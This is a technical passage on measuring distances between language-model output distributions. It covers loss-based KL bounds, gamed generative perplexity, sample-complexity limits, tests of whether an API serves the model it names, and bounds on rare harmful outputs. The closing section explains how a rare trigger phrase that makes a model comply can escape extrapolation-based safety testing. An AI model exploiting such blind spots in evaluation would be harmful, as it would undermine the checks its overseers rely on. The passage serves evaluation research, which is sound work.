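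An average over tokens can also hide where models differ. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds, at sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Between training steps 256 and 2,000, the models became less alike, even though each model's loss kept falling. The larger ones later became more alike again, mostly on frequent tokens. On rare tokens, the models differed more at the end of training than at the start, when they all gave nearly equal probability to every token. Since the names of drugs and people are mostly rare, the average may understate differences that matter.

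### When the target is human text

No one knows the probabilities of the process that produces human text, so neither method above can measure a model's distance from it. The loss gives an upper limit on the forward KL, because it equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the text, which is never negative. A loss of 2 nats per token therefore allows a forward KL of up to 4,000 nats over 2,000 tokens, which is too loose a limit to guarantee anything.

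The entropy of the text can't exceed the better model's loss, so the worse model's KL divergence is at least the difference between the two models' losses. In the weight decay experiments, the losses of the best and worst versions differed by 0.098 nats per token, so the worst version was at least that far from its training distribution. Loss measurements can therefore show that a model is far from human text, but not that it is close.

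For some models, even the loss is out of reach. Diffusion language models start from masked or random text and revise many positions at once over several steps, and no one can efficiently compute the probability that they produce a given text. Researchers usually have them generate text and then measure its perplexity under a fixed model, often a version of GPT-2. Franca and Tong (2026), in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, show why this is unreliable. For a generator $G$ and a scoring model $R$, the log of the perplexity is, per token,

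$$\frac{1}{L}\Big[H(G) + \mathrm{KL}(G\,\|\,R)\Big],$$

where $L$ is the length of the text. In ordinary loss measurements, the entropy term belongs to the data and is the same for every model. Here it belongs to the generator, which can get a better score just by producing less varied text. If the scoring model has the target's probabilities for Australia's capital, a generator that copies them perfectly has a perplexity of 2.11 per answer, while one that always writes "Canberra" has 1.43.

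Franca and Tong also built generators that need no training. One produces the same text every time by repeating a fixed list of the 400 most common tokens, beginning ", the. to of and a in". Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, compared with 17.1 for real web text and 19.3 for the best trained diffusion model. Researchers often check for repetition by measuring the variety of tokens within each sample, but the fixed list also scored better than real text on that measure.

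Measures that compare whole collections of generated and real text did reveal this generator's flaws. On MAUVE, which compares features that GPT-2 extracts from the text, it scored 0.004, where 1 is a perfect match. But by the data-processing inequality, a distance between features is only a lower bound on the distance between the full distributions. The choice of features also affects how models rank. When Franca and Tong changed the network that extracted them, one model went from second place to ninth.

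### When only samples are available

With no probabilities on either side, one can only compare how often each output appears. Even knowing the target's probabilities doesn't help enough. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, give the known result for deciding whether a source of samples equals a known target or differs from it by at least ε, where ε is the sum of absolute differences (twice TV). If there are $n$ possible outputs and nothing else is known about the distributions, the number of samples must be of the order of

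$$\frac{\sqrt{n}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token outputs, so the test needs about $3 \times 10^{23}$ samples even when ε is large. Drawing them at a billion samples a second would take ten million years.

The square root arises because telling the two distributions apart requires repeated outputs. Suppose the target gives all $n$ outputs the same probability, while the model spreads its probability evenly over a random half of them. The TV is 0.5, but until some output appears twice, a sample from either distribution is a list of different texts. Repeats become likely only after about $\sqrt{n}$ draws, for the same reason that a group of 23 people probably includes two with the same birthday.

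If the target also supplies only samples, the test needs even more. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, prove that for large ε the number is of the order of $n^{2/3}/\varepsilon^{4/3}$, which is about $2 \times 10^{31}$ here. Their test takes every output $i$ that occurs at least once, counts its appearances in the two samples, $a_i$ and $b_i$, and computes

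$$Z = \sum_i \left(\frac{(a_i-b_i)^2}{a_i+b_i} - 1\right).$$

An output that occurs once in one sample and never in the other adds zero to this sum. So if no output appears more than once across the two samples, $Z$ is zero whether the distributions are equal or completely different.

These tests also check for an exact match, which trained models never achieve. A test of whether TV is, say, below 0.05 or above 0.1 would be more useful, but Canonne and colleagues show that this takes on the order of $n/\log n$ samples, or about $10^{45}$ in this example.

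Real text requires fewer samples than the worst case because most strings of ten tokens are gibberish with almost no probability. Canonne and colleagues prove that when the target distribution is known, the number of samples needed depends on how its probability is spread, after setting aside its least likely outputs up to a total probability of about ε. If a prompt has a million equally likely answers and the rest are negligible, an equality test needs on the order of 1,000 samples for large ε. But the rare outputs it sets aside may include the most dangerous ones.

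### Testing whether a service runs the model it names

Testers compare chosen features of the outputs instead of the whole distribution. Much of this work concerns companies that sell online access to models and could save money by substituting a cheaper version.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two texts have the same token. If texts from the service match texts from the reference model less often than texts from the same source match each other, the distributions differ. This amounts to estimating

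$$\sum_i \sum_v \big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2,$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ at position $i$. With 25 prompts, an average of ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

The formula ignores how tokens combine. Suppose the target writes "Aspirin: safe" half the time and "Warfarin: dangerous" the other half, while the model writes "Aspirin: dangerous" and "Warfarin: safe", each half the time. Each word is as common at each position in the model's output as in the target's, so this distance is zero, although the TV is 1. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a distance of zero does not prove that the two distributions are equal.

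"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports that, in summer 2024, the outputs of 11 out of 31 services offering Llama models differed in distribution from those of the weights Meta had released. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been. On a set of programming problems, the distance explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences, partly because two models can fail in different ways.

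A test that finds no difference between two models is weak evidence that they are close. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of quantised models from that of the originals, but the classifiers were right only 49–52% of the time. When the researchers applied the test by Gao and colleagues to smaller quantised models, it detected the change less than 20% of the time. Yet if the median of 0.44 bits per byte from Kishino and colleagues is even roughly right, someone who could compute a text's probability under both models could easily tell which one wrote it, for most texts of a few hundred words.

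Some services return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, which makes testing far more sensitive. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" repeatedly and compare the average log probabilities of the first token in the reply. They use averages because the values fluctuate even between identical requests. On 290 altered versions of five models, their test gave an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the test by Gao and colleagues. Chauvin and colleagues' test could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

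However, only 23% of the reachable services on one large marketplace returned log probabilities. The test can also miss changes that affect only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers shorter. It will also flag changes too small for any user to notice, so an alarm is weak evidence of a meaningful change in behaviour.

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tests models' identities using only one-word answers to requests such as naming a random number between 1 and 100. A model gives some answers much more often than others, and Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time. Bruckner questioned 165 models in four languages and compared their answer frequencies using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL that runs from 0 to 1. With the threshold set so that both error rates were equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of true identities and accepted 7.3% of false ones.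 The median distance between two halves of the same model's answers was 0.140, which shows how far limited samples can push an estimate above zero.

Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of companies serving the same model. In ten pairs, the distance was greater than that between the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The median distance for the 34 pairs was 0.227, and the typical distance between different models was 0.463, although Bruckner describes the ten pairs as differing more than two different models typically do. Updated weights or openly disclosed quantisation could also explain such differences. Even a perfect match would show only that two services pick numbers, colours and cities in the same way, and they could still respond differently to a request for a weapon.

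Embeddings capture more of an answer's meaning, but the average distance between them also depends on the randomness of sampling. Qiao and colleagues collected one response from each of 32 models to each of 10,000 prompts and averaged the distances between the embeddings. They found that models from different companies were closer together the later they were released. But if two identical models each answer "yes" half the time and "no" otherwise, their answers will differ on about half the prompts, so the average distance will be above zero even though the TV is zero.

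### Rare outputs

Testing for one particular behaviour is much easier than comparing whole distributions, unless the behaviour is rare. If it occurs with probability $p$, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ independent outputs is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np},$$

which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. So if a test of $n$ outputs finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$.

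Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of their harmful questions. If none of the answers to a question were harmful, the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers is 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a question asked a million times a day could still get 300 harmful answers. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes three million answers with no harmful ones among them.

The rule assumes that the test prompts have the same mix as the prompts in use, and that the judge recognises every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to $6/n$. Testers who want 95% confidence about 100 behaviours at once need to use a limit of about $7.6/n$ for each.

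Someone with access to the model's probabilities can compute exactly how likely it is to produce one particular harmful text, however small the chance. But the same harmful instructions can be worded in countless ways, and adding up the probabilities of all of them is impossible.

Jones and colleagues instead extrapolate from a limited number of queries. They estimate the probability that each query leads to the behaviour, and look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as they add queries. The negative natural log of the highest probability falls roughly as a power of the number of queries. Suppose it is 20 among 100 queries and 15 among 1,000, a fall of a quarter for a tenfold increase. It should then be about 6.3 among a million queries, so the worst query would lead to the behaviour about 0.2% of the time. Jones and colleagues report that such forecasts predicted harmful behaviours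 in up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

This works only if the most dangerous queries follow the same pattern as the ones in the test. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains a phrase that makes the model comply every time. A test of 1,000 queries has only a 1% chance of including it, so the forecast will probably still be 0.2%. In a million queries, the model would comply with about ten that contain the phrase.
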